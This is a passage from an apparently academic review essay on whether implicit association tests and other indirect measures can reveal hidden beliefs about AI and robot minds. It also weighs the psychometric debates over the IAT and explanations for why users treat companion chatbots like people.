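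Chatbots may resemble these unfamiliar targets more than racial groups do. Many users already think a chatbot is only a program, but talking with it may give them a different impression. Before any test of unspoken beliefs, researchers could ask users to predict their scores. If the predictions were accurate, it would be hard to call the associations unconscious. Poor predictions could also result from a noisy test, since nobody can predict random variation, so researchers would still have to rule that out.

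People might also know how they react but not notice how it affects their judgement. In a study by Gawronski, Geschke and Banse (2003), participants interpreted ambiguous behaviour more negatively when the person came from another social group. The effect was larger for participants who showed more bias on an IAT, but was unrelated to their questionnaire answers. Gawronski now points out that the study was flawed because the IAT used faces, whereas the questionnaire asked about cultural differences and relations between groups. The IAT may have predicted the effect better because reactions to faces matter more when people judge a person, and a questionnaire about the same faces might have done equally well.

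### How well do scores predict behaviour?

Estimates of how well the IAT predicts behaviour are all fairly low. Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues (2009) combined studies on many topics, including politics and consumer choices, and found an average correlation of 0.27. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) looked only at racial and ethnic discrimination, and found a correlation of about 0.15 for race. Gawronski reports average correlations between 0.12 and 0.28 across four meta-analyses, including one of priming tasks, so scores on these indirect tests account for between 1% and 8% of the variance in behaviour.

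The estimates differ partly because the meta-analyses covered different topics and kinds of behaviour. How closely the test matches the behaviour matters even more. In a meta-analysis of behaviour towards social groups, Kurdi and colleagues (2019) found an average correlation of 0.37 when the IAT and the behaviour corresponded closely, and 0.02 when they did not.

Amodio and Devine (2006) provide an example of such a match. Their indirect measure of liking predicted how much participants wanted to befriend someone of another race, but not how well they expected that person to do in a trivia task. For an indirect measure of stereotypes, it was the other way round. (Oswald and colleagues later identified a possible error in the results for liking.)

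This lesson probably carries over to chatbots. A test of whether users associate a chatbot with feeling might predict whether they turn to it for comfort, but there is little reason to expect the test to predict whether they accept the chatbot's answer to a sum. A test of associations with knowledge or competence would be better suited to predicting that.

Many theories also predict that indirect measures work best for behaviour that people don't think about, such as how close they sit to someone. Comparisons of spontaneous and deliberate behaviour within one study tended to support this, but comparisons between studies showed no such pattern. Machery dismissed the within-study results because the researchers had not preregistered their hypotheses. Gawronski and colleagues replied that the same was true of most studies Machery relied on. They suspect that comparisons between studies miss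 the effect because researchers often observe spontaneous behaviour only once, which makes the measurement unreliable. Both explanations are possible, and large preregistered studies that measure both kinds of behaviour equally reliably could decide between them.

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) argued that even if test scores are only weakly related to behaviour, the effects across a whole society can be large. Similarly, if a slight tendency to see a mind in a chatbot made each of its millions of users a little more likely to accept bad advice, the total harm could be considerable. But the test would still be a poor way to identify which users needed help.

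### Does the IAT add anything to a questionnaire?

An IAT is useful only if it adds something to what people say when asked. In *The Implicit Association Test* (2021), which started the latest round of the dispute, Schimmack estimated that about 20% of the variance in race IAT scores reflects racial preferences, compared with 64% for political orientation in political IATs. Schimmack also found little or no evidence that the IAT measures anything that questionnaires do not.

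The argument is that two indirect tests of the same hidden attitude should agree with each other better than with self-ratings. In one large dataset, race IAT scores correlated at 0.31 with self-ratings but only 0.24 with evaluative priming, an indirect test in which participants briefly see a face and then classify a word as good or bad. For politics, the correlations were 0.63 with self-ratings and 0.38 with evaluative priming.

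This comparison is a little unfair to the IAT, because evaluative priming is unreliable and would correlate weakly with anything. A fairer test is whether priming correlates more strongly with the IAT or with self-ratings. For race, it correlated more strongly with the IAT (0.24) than with self-ratings (0.15), but for politics the two correlations were nearly equal (0.38 and 0.39). The two race tests may therefore reflect something that self-ratings don't, though it could be a side effect of measuring speed rather than a hidden attitude.

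Vianello and Bar-Anan (2021) analysed the same data in *Can the Implicit Association Test Measure Automatic Judgment?* and reached a different conclusion. The table shows how strongly direct and indirect measures each predicted three outcomes in each side's model, controlling for the other type of measure. A value of 0.5 means the outcome rises by half a standard deviation when the predictor rises by one standard deviation. The figures for Vianello and Bar-Anan come from Schimmack's reproduction of their model.

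| Outcome | Predictor | Vianello and Bar-Anan | Schimmack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interracial contact | Direct | −0.24 | −0.49 |
| | Indirect | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| Voting intentions | Direct | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| | Indirect | 0.16 | −0.17 |
| Past voting | Direct | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| | Indirect | 0.66 | 0.11 |

Indirect measures contributed significantly to predicting contact and past voting in Vianello and Bar-Anan's model, but not in Schimmack's. Schimmack argues that his model is simpler and fits the data better. Vianello and Bar-Anan respond that theory should guide the choice of model, and that other well-founded choices lead to different results. For politics, the dispute may be impossible to settle with these data because the direct and indirect factors correlated at 0.9. They shared 81% of their variance, so a small change in the model could change how much of the prediction is attributed to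 each.

Schimmack also calculates from the 2019 meta-analysis that even a perfectly reliable IAT would explain only about 2% of the differences in behaviour beyond what questionnaires explain. Some of the studies behind that figure are weak. One, with 12 participants, reported a correlation of 0.58 between race IAT scores and brain activity. If only 20% of the variance in the scores is valid, the true correlation would be 0.58/√0.2, or about 1.3, and no correlation can exceed 1.

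Schimmack found eight studies of whether IATs about suicide improve predictions of suicide attempts over the next three to six months. Five reported a significant improvement, but studies of that size would be expected to find one only about 42% of the time, which suggests that some unsuccessful studies were never published. The first study recorded only two attempts. A chatbot company that wanted to use response times to identify emotionally dependent users should expect similar problems, because serious harm is rare and studying it takes very large samples.

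The choice of indirect test also matters. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* compared four tests on 250 outcomes, and no two led to the same conclusion in more than 75% of the analyses. A version of the IAT with a single target category improved on questionnaires nearly twice as often as the next best test. This is encouraging for research on AI, because such a test could use "chatbot" as its only target, without comparing chatbots with people.

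### Does changing the score change behaviour?

If an IAT measures a cause of behaviour, changing that cause should change both the score and the behaviour. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019) tested this in a meta-analysis of 492 studies that tried to change scores on indirect measures such as the IAT. The scores often changed only slightly, and the changes did not explain changes in behaviour.

The effects also fade quickly. Lai and colleagues compared 17 ways to reduce racial bias on the IAT, then followed up the nine most effective. All nine lowered scores immediately, but none had a lasting effect. Gawronski notes that participants took the tests online and may have been somewhere else for the second one, so the change may have lasted only in the original setting.

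Machery regards the results on behaviour as a major problem for the claim that what the IAT measures has any influence on what people do. Gawronski and colleagues reply that a score depends on several things, including how well someone copes with a difficult sorting task, and that a procedure may change one of these that has nothing to do with the behaviour. They also regard sorting words on a screen as a kind of behaviour. Sorting words and choosing a seat might both depend on the same attitude, but changing how someone sorts words would not in itself affect where she sits.

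This reply explains why the results don't disprove a causal role, but it doesn't provide evidence for one. Defenders would need to find a procedure that changes the underlying attitude and show that both the scores and the behaviour change as a result. Until they do, it remains possible that the attitude has little effect on behaviour.

The same problem would arise with chatbots. Suppose a company added a reminder that its chatbot has no feelings, and users then paired "chatbot" with feeling words more slowly. The company couldn't conclude that users had become less dependent on the chatbot. The reminder might have changed only which words came to mind during the test, so researchers would have to measure dependence separately.

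### People or their surroundings?

Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2017) proposed that scores on indirect tests mostly reflect ideas that people's surroundings bring to mind. This would explain why, in research on prejudice, one person's score can change considerably within weeks, yet six-year-olds show about as much bias on average as adults. If children and adults encounter the same associations in the same culture, their averages will be similar even though individual scores fluctuate.

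Averages can also be precise when individual scores are not, because random errors largely cancel out across a thousand people. An IAT that is useless for diagnosing one person may therefore still show a difference between two regions or two years. However, Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Self-report measures outperform implicit tools in assessing thoughts and feelings* that averages of questionnaire answers show similar patterns and often predict outcomes better.

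Gawronski and colleagues conclude that people differ systematically in how they respond to a given situation, but these differences may not carry over to another. If scores depended only on the situation, keeping the context the same would not have made differences between people as stable as they were in the study with background pictures. Jost (2019), in *The IAT Is Dead, Long Live the IAT*, also defends the IAT as a measure of attitudes that vary with context, and objects to judging it like a measure of height.

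In tests about AI, a change in the average score might therefore reflect what people have been reading and watching more than what they believe. After a popular film about a lovesick chatbot, users might find it easier to pair "chatbot" with "jealous" without believing that any real chatbot gets jealous, just as people associate dragons with fire without believing in dragons.

### From liking to minds

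The associations an IAT measures are more closely tied to liking than to belief. A warm reaction to a face is at least part of liking it, but a person can associate "chatbot" with "conscious" without believing that chatbots are conscious. A philosopher who has spent years arguing that they aren't might link the two words more closely than anyone else. Believing something means taking it to be true, and the speed with which a person sorts words does not show whether she does.

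IATs about stereotypes are closer to the case of AI minds, because they measure what people associate with a group rather than how much they like it. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, asked participants to predict their scores on five IATs about gender stereotypes. The participants' predictions were accurate, and better than those of other participants chosen at random. So people can predict their scores for stereotypes as well as for likes and dislikes. They can also predict them for topics that aren't sensitive: in *Awareness and Calibration*, participants predicted the pattern of their IAT scores for baked goods, with a median correlation of 0.59.

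The figures for prediction may carry over less well to beliefs about AI minds. The IAT did best with politics, where many people hold firm and opposing views, and *The Implicit Association Test* attributes most of its validity there to the difference between the two camps. Opinion on whether chatbots have minds isn't divided this way. Most people doubt that chatbots are conscious but don't rule it out, and many may never have considered the question. An IAT about AI minds might therefore work more like the self-esteem IAT, whose scores correlated at only 0.13 with self-ratings in the dataset that Schimmack and his critics analysed.

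It is also unclear how far people's reasons for concealing prejudice apply to beliefs about AI minds. Someone who dislikes an ethnic group may fear being condemned for saying so, whereas a user who says her chatbot has feelings risks looking naive, which is probably easier to bear. If users have less reason to hide their views, researchers have a weaker case for using indirect tests instead of asking them directly.

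### The case for asking people

Gawronski defended indirect measures against Machery, but later argued that researchers should usually prefer questionnaires. In *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures*, Corneille and Gawronski (2024) argue that researchers often choose indirect measures because of mistaken assumptions about the drawbacks of self-report. The two positions are compatible because an indirect measure can have some value and still be worse than a questionnaire.

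One of these assumptions is that people can adjust their answers to a questionnaire to make a good impression but cannot control their responses in an indirect test. Kara-Yakoubian, who summarises the paper, notes that indirect scores also change when experimenters emphasise unprejudiced responses. People can also fake IAT results. According to *On the Death of Implicit Association Tests (IATs)*, they do so by slowing down or speeding up, and by making more or fewer mistakes, in either of the two pairings.

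Corneille and Gawronski point out that researchers can also put people under time pressure when they ask a direct question, which casts doubt on another assumption, that only indirect measures capture automatic responses. For example, researchers could give a user one second to answer whether her chatbot can feel pain, then let her answer again without a time limit. If she changed her answer from "yes" to "no", this would suggest that something about the chatbot initially inclined her to say yes.

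Corneille and Gawronski also argue that self-reports are more reliable and predict behaviour better, including the spontaneous behaviour that indirect measures were supposed to predict best. Self-reports are also more flexible, which may be their most useful advantage for studying AI minds. With a questionnaire, researchers can ask respondents whether a chatbot feels anything at all, what it feels and how sure they are, while an IAT requires them to sort everything into two categories.

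In *The Great Implicit Bias Bamboozle*, a largely enthusiastic essay about the paper, Inzlicht passes on Gawronski's caution that people may well act on biases they are unaware of, even if the IAT doesn't measure them. Similarly, if every response-time test of beliefs about chatbots failed, users could still hold beliefs they don't know about, but researchers would have no evidence of them from those tests.

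Moreau (2025) objected that Corneille and Gawronski had misrepresented the strengths and weaknesses of questionnaires and indirect measures. He argued that stability over time matters only for stable constructs, and that questionnaires may be too coarse to detect subtle changes between situations. He also considered it unfair to compare how well the two predict behaviour, because researchers typically use indirect measures for broad constructs that people cannot consciously access.

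Corneille and Gawronski (2025), in *Reply to 'Temporal stability in measurements matters only for stable constructs'*, accept the point about stability, but say they raised it because researchers often use indirect measures to predict later behaviour. They know of no evidence that indirect measures are better at detecting momentary states, for which many validated questionnaires exist. They also see no reason why measuring a broader construct should be an advantage, and say that Moreau offered no argument against their evidence on awareness. They limit their conclusion to the tests usually called implicit measures, such as the IAT, and don't extend it to every task that uses response times, so a method such as mouse tracking could still be useful.

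Moreau's remaining suggestion was to combine questionnaires with indirect measures to separate stable traits from momentary changes. Corneille and Gawronski answer that the two kinds of measure differ in so many ways that a difference between their results is hard to interpret. They suggest that researchers could instead compare questionnaires about traits with questionnaires about states. For example, researchers could ask a user whether her chatbot can care about her, and then ask her every evening for two weeks how much it had seemed to care that day. She might say that it seemed to care on the evenings when she confided in it, but still say that it cannot really care about anyone. She would have reported both her impression and her opinion, and researchers would not need to assume a hidden belief to explain why she thanked it.

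## Why do direct and indirect measures disagree?

When researchers give the same people a questionnaire and a response-time test about robots, the two sets of scores are usually weakly correlated or not correlated at all. The test may be detecting beliefs people don't know they have, but the correlation can also be weak because the scores are unreliable, the two measures ask about different things, or people choose not to say what they think.

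### The correlations for robots and AI

Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022) tested 158 Dutch and 162 Japanese people online for *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*. Participants filled in the Negative Attitude Towards Robots Scale, which has separate parts on interacting with robots, their influence on society and robots with emotions. They then took an IAT that paired robots and humans with good and bad words, and another in which avatars (humanlike figures on a screen) replaced the robots.

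Wullenkord and Eyssel (2022), in *Diversity Training With Robots*, tried out an exercise meant to reduce prejudice among colleagues. Their 55 participants wrote a story about the everyday life of the humanoid robot NAO. Before and after, they took an IAT with robots, humans and words such as "joy" and "hate", and answered six questionnaires. One asked about robots' mental capacities, such as how far they can experience joy. The others asked about attitudes, anxiety, liking and willingness to have contact with robots.

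*Testing Implicit Attitudes Toward Prospective Military Reconnaissance Robots* (2025) compared Spot, a doglike robot, with a tracked vehicle. 113 undergraduates sorted pictures of the two robots together with positive and negative words. They also filled in the negative attitude scale and a questionnaire about robots in positions of power, with items such as "a robot can command me".

The table shows whether each measure concerned mind or liking, which here includes any favourable or unfavourable attitude.

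| Study | Indirect measure | Direct measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diana and colleagues, Dutch | Liking: robots or humans | Liking: robots | 0.31, 0.23, 0.23 |
| Diana and colleagues, Japanese | Liking: robots or humans | Liking: robots | −0.07, −0.09, −0.03 |
| Wullenkord and Eyssel, before the story | Liking: robots or humans | Liking and mind: robots | None significant |
| Wullenkord and Eyssel, after the story | Liking: robots or humans | Mind: robots | −0.36, −0.33 |
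| *Testing Implicit Attitudes Toward Prospective Military Reconnaissance Robots* | Liking: Spot or tracked vehicle | Liking: robots; comfort with their power | −0.09; 0.05 |

None of the indirect measures in the table concerned mind. The correlation of −0.36 is between a mind questionnaire and a liking test, the IAT. A high IAT score meant a preference for humans, so the negative correlation means that people with a stronger preference for humans attributed less mind to robots. Wullenkord and Eyssel suggest that the second IAT may have measured implicit anthropomorphism instead of attitudes. But if they correlated all six questionnaires with the IAT in every combination of before and after, they ran 24 tests and would expect about one significant result by chance.

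Other studies of robots also differ on how closely direct and indirect measures agree. Koch (2017), in *Implicit Vs Explicit Measures of Trust in Human Robot Interaction*, found a weak negative relationship between the two among 53 people. But among the French students who had to recognise words for complex feelings after seeing "robot" or "human", the delay after "robot" accounted for about a third of the variation in their stated attitudes to robots.

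Some researchers report a disagreement between group averages instead. In *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008) found that staff at a Japanese and a US university both had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots, although the Japanese staff reported many more experiences with robots. Group averages don't show whether the people with the warmest associations also gave the warmest answers.

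Fietta, Zecchinato and colleagues (2022) studied attitudes to AI in general in *Dissociation between Users' Explicit and Implicit Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 829 people for their opinion of AI and gave them an IAT that used good and bad words and pictures of people and machines doing the same jobs, such as a delivery boy and a delivery drone. They classified each person as positive, neutral or negative on each measure, and 87% of people fell into different groups on the two measures.

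The share of participants counted as dissociated depends heavily on the cutoffs the researchers chose. The IAT put 77% of participants in the negative group, while the questionnaire put only 6% there. At least 71% would therefore have counted as dissociated even if both measures had ranked participants in the same order by how much they liked AI. The IAT also compared AI with humans, while the questionnaire measured attitudes toward AI alone, so someone who likes AI but likes people more would count as dissociated even though her answers were consistent.

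The remaining disagreement is considerable. Fietta and colleagues found a mismatch for 87% of participants, the same rate that their totals would have produced if the two measures were unrelated. Sorting people into three groups discards a lot of detail, so a modest correlation may still exist, but these groupings show no sign of one.

### Two kinds of anthropomorphism

One explanation is that people hold two attitudes, an older one and a newer one. Payne, Burkley and Stokes (2008), in *Why Do Implicit and Explicit Attitude Tests Diverge?*, compare this view to archaeology, with the newer attitude lying on top of the older one. In this view, people report the newer attitude when asked, while an indirect test detects the older one. For example, a user might have learned that chatbots only predict words but still have her earlier impression that anything that talks has a mind.

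Złotowski and colleagues designed their quiz-show experiment with the robot Robovie to test a similar idea. In their account, a fast, automatic process classifies an object as humanlike, which they call implicit anthropomorphism. A slower, reflective process may then correct this judgement, and the result is explicit anthropomorphism.

To separate the two, they gave the 40 students different instructions after the quiz. Half were told that they would have to discuss and explain their answers, which should encourage reflection, and the other half that their answers would be anonymous. They predicted that the instructions would affect only the questionnaires, while Robovie's displays of emotion would affect both the questionnaires and the priming task. They also had Robovie ask each student, at the end of the quiz, to rate its performance from 1 to 100. They treated these ratings as a sign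 of how socially the students treated Robovie, and expected them to be related to the priming task but not to the questionnaires.

Neither prediction held. The instructions made no significant difference to the questionnaire answers, and Robovie's emotions had no significant effect on the priming task. The performance ratings were also unrelated to the priming task. They were related to one questionnaire, but only among students who expected anonymity. In that group, students who attributed more human traits to Robovie gave higher performance ratings, and these attributions accounted for 22% of the variation in ratings, compared with almost none in the other group.

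Złotowski and colleagues proposed their model of dual anthropomorphism to explain this result. According to the model, implicit and explicit anthropomorphism can coexist, and the implicit kind comes to mind automatically. People report their implicit view even in a questionnaire unless they have the motivation and mental capacity to retrieve their explicit one. Students who expected anonymity would therefore have reported their implicit view, which had also influenced their performance ratings, while those who expected to explain themselves would have reported their explicit view.

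The evidence for the model is weak. Each group had only 20 students, and a standard comparison of the two correlations, using the published figures, gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the difference between the groups may be due to chance. A simpler explanation is that students who expected a discussion may have chosen answers they could defend. Robovie also received higher performance ratings when it showed emotion (72.6, compared with 63.9), although implicit anthropomorphism should be hard to change according to the model. Złotowski and colleagues acknowledge this inconsistency and suggest that people may have several implicit attitudes to a robot, but with that addition the model could accommodate almost any result.

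Research on other topics provides better evidence that the two kinds of measure can reflect different things. In *A Multitrait-Multimethod Validation of the Implicit Association Test*, 287 people took IATs and answered questionnaires on up to seven topics. After the researchers separated the effects of the method from those of the attitudes, a model with two related attitudes per topic still fitted the data better than a model with one. Schimmack's later analyses found little that was unique to the IAT, which is evidence against two separate attitudes.

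The most convincing evidence that direct and indirect measures capture different things would be one experience that changes only the indirect score and another that changes only the direct score. Surdel, Bigman and colleagues (2024), in *Judging Robot Ability*, took a similar approach in six studies with 2,660 people, who learned what a robot could do by playing a competitive game with it. Their implicit and explicit impressions of its competence differed in some respects, which suggests that people don't always use the same information in the same way to form the two. The studies don't show that participants were unaware of either impression, and people can consider a machine competent without thinking that it has a mind.

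### How much is noise?

Random error weakens any correlation. If researchers know how reliable two measures are, they can estimate by how much:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose users' associations with chatbots and their stated opinions really correlate at 0.5. If the response-time test has a reliability of 0.5 and the questionnaire 0.8, researchers would expect to observe a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.32. The two would then appear to share 10% of their variance when they really share 25%.

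Researchers can also use the formula in reverse, to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. The strongest correlation among the Dutch participants was 0.31, between the IAT and a questionnaire scale with a reliability of about 0.7. If the IAT's reliability was 0.80, which is typical within one sitting, the true correlation would be about 0.4. For lasting attitudes, researchers would use the typical reliability across separate occasions (0.50), and the true correlation would be a little over 0.5. Much of the apparent disagreement between the measures could therefore be noise.

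Noise is a poor explanation for the Japanese results. Correcting a near-zero correlation for measurement error leaves it near zero unless one of the measures is almost entirely error. The Japanese participants' questionnaire answers were generally more reliable than the Dutch participants', so that measure would have to be the IAT. Noise explains even less in the study of military robots, where the IAT had an internal consistency of 0.89.

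The correction is accurate only if the reliability figures are. In Wullenkord and Eyssel's study, the IAT's internal consistency was 0.61 before the story and 0.59 afterwards. The formula implies that the before and after scores should correlate at no more than √(0.61 × 0.59), or 0.60, but they correlated at 0.73. Either internal consistency understated the test's reliability, or the high correlation was partly due to chance. Using the internal consistencies to correct the IAT's correlation of −0.36 with mind attribution gives −0.54, which may therefore be too strong.

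If noise is the main reason direct and indirect measures disagree, the correlation between them should rise when researchers use longer tests or average several sittings. If the correlation stays low when both measures are highly reliable, there must be another reason.

### Tests that differ in form

A questionnaire and an IAT differ in what they show people and in how researchers score the responses, as well as in directness. Payne and colleagues argue that tests with such different structures would correlate weakly even if both measured the same attitude. They call the similarity between two tests' methods structural fit. The formula that corrects for random error can't correct for poor fit, because poor fit isn't random.

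To test this, the researchers used the affect misattribution procedure, an indirect test that doesn't rely on response times. Participants see a Black or white face for a tenth of a second, then, after a short gap, a Chinese character. They rate how pleasant the character is on a four-point scale, and the researchers warn them not to let the face influence them. People still tend to transfer their reaction to the face onto the character, so the ratings indirectly measure how they feel about the faces.

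This procedure has the advantage of a direct version with the same pictures, timing and scale, in which the participant rates the face and tries to ignore the character. The two versions therefore differ mainly in whether she intends to express her reaction to the face or keep it out of her answer. In the first study, 75 students completed both versions and two conventional questionnaires about race.

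| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Indirect ratings and the questionnaires | 0.25 and 0.24 |
| Direct ratings and the questionnaires | 0.25 and 0.26 |
| Indirect and direct ratings | 0.64 |
| The two questionnaires | 0.68 |

The direct ratings agreed with the questionnaires, which are also direct measures, no better than the indirect ratings did. They were much more closely related to the indirect ratings, which had the same format. This suggests that the difference between direct and indirect measures wasn't what mattered most. Noise can't explain these results, because correcting for it raises the correlations between the indirect ratings and the questionnaires only to about 0.3, but raises the correlation between the two kinds of rating to about 0.9.

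A shared format could also make two tests agree too well, for example if some participants rated the faces both times despite the instructions. Payne and colleagues ran a further study to rule this out. Ebersole, Andrighetto and colleagues (2020) also found a strong link between matched measures in *Many Labs 5*, a much larger replication with 1,103 students in the United States and Italy. The correlations were 0.47 and 0.58 in the two American groups.

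None of the robot studies in the table matched its measures this way. Fietta and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study and suggest asking people how good it is to use AI instead of humans for the jobs shown in the pictures, such as driving a car. If poor fit is the main reason for the disagreement, answers to such questions should agree much better with IAT scores than answers to a general question about AI do.

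Direct measures of mind can disagree with each other too. Koban and Banks (2024), in *It feels, therefore it is*, combined six studies in which 967 people rated a robot on 20 mental capacities and then said whether it had a mind, yes or no. People who thought the robot could feel emotions were more likely to say yes, but the link was moderate. Ratings of its social and moral capacities, such as telling right from wrong, did not significantly predict the answer. Since two direct measures can agree this imperfectly about the same robot, a weak correlation between a direct measure and a sorting task is not surprising.

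### Questions about different things

Even tests with the same format can disagree if they are about different objects. In the clearest example, the study of military robots, the IAT measured whether students preferred Spot to the tracked vehicle, while the questionnaires measured their attitudes toward robots in general. A student who loves robots and a student who fears them may both prefer the one that looks like a dog. There was therefore little reason to expect the measures to correlate, but the study presents the lack of correlation as a sign that implicit tests reveal attitudes people don't report.

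In Diana and colleagues' study, neither the Dutch nor the Japanese participants' questionnaire answers correlated with their results on the IAT about avatars. This is unsurprising, because the questionnaire was about robots. Even when both tests were about robots, participants may have had different machines in mind during each. They answered the questionnaire first so that the pictures in the IAT would not influence their idea of a robot. Someone who answered it while thinking of a robot from a film would then have sorted pictures of commercially available machines in the IAT.

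Research on chatbots could easily run into the same problem. A user who says that chatbots have no feelings may be thinking of the technology as a whole. When she apologises to her chatbot, she is responding to that particular one, perhaps after months of conversations. To test this explanation, researchers could ask her about the chatbot she uses, by name and straight after a conversation. If her answer then matched her behaviour better, the disagreement would have come from comparing her opinion of chatbots in general with her reaction to one of them.

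Liking and mind attribution are also different things, so a test of liking should correlate better with questions about liking than with questions about mind. Wullenkord and Eyssel found the opposite after the story-writing exercise, when the IAT correlated with mind attribution but not with stated liking. This is weak evidence because there were so few participants, but it suggests that researchers can't rely on the words in an IAT to determine what it measures.

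### Do people have something to hide?

People may also hide their opinions when they answer questionnaires. Payne and colleagues compare this explanation to fishing at different points in a river. Indirect tests measure an attitude before people edit it for others, while questionnaires measure it afterward. This makes sense for racial prejudice, but people have much less reason to hide a dislike of robots or AI. Fietta and colleagues' participants answered anonymously online, and it is hard to see why many would have pretended to like AI.

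People may be embarrassed to admit that a machine seems to have a mind. Koban and Banks suggest that those who deny it may be unwilling to report what they experienced, because they realise they have broken a social norm by treating a simple machine as a social partner. But any such taboo can't be very strong, since about one in six respondents to the Sentience Institute's latest survey called some current AIs sentient.

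If concealment were the main reason, direct and indirect measures should agree better when people feel free to speak. Payne and colleagues found this pattern for race. Their matched measures correlated at 0.71 among students encouraged to be frank and 0.31 among those told to guard against bias. Ebersole and colleagues repeated the experiment and found no reliable difference in Italy. In the United States, they found a lower correlation among students encouraged to be frank (0.47) than among those told to guard against bias (0.58).

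Ebersole and colleagues think the instructions may not have had the intended effect, and some prejudiced participants may have reacted against being told not to be biased. Their result shows that researchers have trouble producing the expected pattern even for race, where the motive for concealment is obvious, but it doesn't rule out that people sometimes hide their attitudes. Researchers could test for concealment about chatbots by comparing named interviews with anonymous questionnaires. If anonymous users attributed more mind to the chatbot and their answers agreed better with an indirect test, concealment would be a good explanation. But those users would have known what they believed all along, so the belief would be private, not unconscious.

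### Why a low correlation is not a hidden belief

A correlation shows whether two measures rank people in a similar order, not whether people believe more than they say. Suppose every user unconsciously attributed exactly 30 points more feeling to her chatbot than she admitted in a questionnaire. A perfect indirect test would correlate with the questionnaire at 1, despite these hidden beliefs. The correlation could be zero if nobody had a hidden belief and the indirect test measured only how quickly people switch between sorting rules.

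To find a hidden belief, researchers would have to show that people attribute more mind to the chatbot on the indirect measure than on the direct one, which requires two scores on a common scale. Payne and colleagues warn against comparing the average ratings from their two tasks, even though both use the same four points, because a rating of a Chinese character doesn't mean the same as a rating of a face. An IAT score and a questionnaire rating are even harder to compare.

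Fietta and colleagues interpret their results as showing that people are less favourable to AI than they say. If they are right, the disagreement between the measures reflects hidden reservations about AI and doesn't support the idea that people secretly see a mind in it.

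## Is treating an AI as a person evidence of a hidden belief?

Even if researchers could perfectly measure how someone treats a chatbot, they would still have to explain why. Suppose a woman has talked to a companion chatbot called Robin every night for six months. She no longer needs it and wants to stop paying, and she has saved a copy of their conversations. But when the app asks her to confirm that she wants to delete Robin, she puts it off until the next day. If a friend asked, she would sincerely say that Robin is a program with no mind.

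Philosophers and psychologists have at least six explanations for behaviour like this, and only one is straightforwardly an unconscious belief. They developed most of these explanations for robots, racial bias or fear of heights, so the predictions about Robin are mostly inferred.

### Does she mean it?

Some users believe a chatbot has a mind and will say so. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, calls an attribution of a mental state "unironic" if the person means it literally and would sincerely endorse it on reflection, as when someone says their dog is anxious about a thunderstorm. An "ironic" attribution is playful or merely useful, as when a reader sympathises with a character in a novel.

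Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious, and he sought legal representation for it before Google dismissed him. He was clearly sincere, since few people would take such risks for a game. Shevlin also cites a Global Dialogues survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, in which about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. Some of them may have believed it only briefly, but they could all report the belief, so no indirect test was needed to reveal it.

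The woman would deny on reflection that Robin can be hurt, so by Shevlin's definition she isn't sincere in treating it as if it could. But her reluctance may not feel playful to her. Shevlin accepts that the distinction isn't always clear and that some users may not know how seriously they take their own words. A user may also be sincere in attributing some mental states but not others. She might mean literally that Robin knows her sister's name, but say "Robin will miss me" figuratively.

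### Robin as a character

If the woman doesn't mean it literally, she may be playing along. In *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) try to explain why people talk to robots as if they were people or pets, even though they know the robots are machines. They argue that people treat a social robot as a depiction of someone, much as they treat a puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. They also count voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa as depictions, so the account should extend to chatbots.

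According to Clark and Fischer, people can see a depiction in three ways. The woman can see Robin as software that puts text on a screen, see the text as a character's words, or imagine the scene the text depicts, in which a friend is asking about her day.

People can switch quickly between these perspectives. Clark and Fischer describe a robot called Smooth that served water to three Danish adults and talked to them in English. When it said "Cheers!", a woman they call Beth raised her glass and answered "Cheers", although the robot had no arms to raise a glass with. She then spoke to her companions in Danish in front of it, which would have been very rude if it had been a person.

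On this account, Robin's user hesitates much as a novelist might before killing off a favourite character. Her reluctance is real, but it doesn't depend on a belief she would deny having. She should therefore be able to drop the pretence when something important is at stake. A reminder that Robin is a program should make little difference, because she already knows that.

Shevlin doubts that users can stay detached in this way from a companion chatbot. Readers can easily stay detached from a novel, but companies often design companion apps to break down that distance, with emotional language and a chatbot that says "I". The user then has to keep suppressing the social reactions that the app is meant to produce. Carroll (2023), in *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy*, raises the related problem that interactive depictions blur the line between character and prop. The software that presents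 Robin also writes Robin's lines, whereas a puppet needs a puppeteer to speak for it.

Clark and Fischer can reply that people don't have to keep up the pretence all the time, since Beth dropped it within moments. But Beth had only just met Smooth, and someone who has confided in a chatbot for months may drop it less often. Malle and Zhao (2023) point out that Clark and Fischer make two claims: that robots are depictions, and that people think of them that way. Robin might be a depiction even if the woman has stopped thinking of it as one.

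### Habit

Nass and Moon explain such behaviour without appealing to belief or pretence. They describe politeness and reciprocity as "overlearned", meaning that people have practised them with each other so often that they no longer need to think about them. They also concluded that people were not deliberately treating computers socially, which seems to rule out playing along. The woman has learned over many years not to leave a friend without a word. Robin's name and friendly messages could trigger that habit even if she has no view about its mind.

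Clark and Fischer's example is hard to explain if people respond to machines automatically, because Beth's two companions met the same robot and didn't respond to it socially. A defender of the theory could answer that the cues were stronger for Beth because she was standing in front of Smooth. But if each exception needs its own explanation, the theory predicts very little. The evidence for mindless politeness to computers is also weaker now that the best-known experiment has failed to replicate.

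Habit also explains a quick "sorry" better than it explains a day's delay, because a day gives the woman plenty of time to think. If her hesitation is mindless, it should end once she pays attention to what she is doing. A reminder should end it at least for a moment, and so should an important reason to delete Robin. She would also probably have no idea why she stopped if someone asked her.

### Alief

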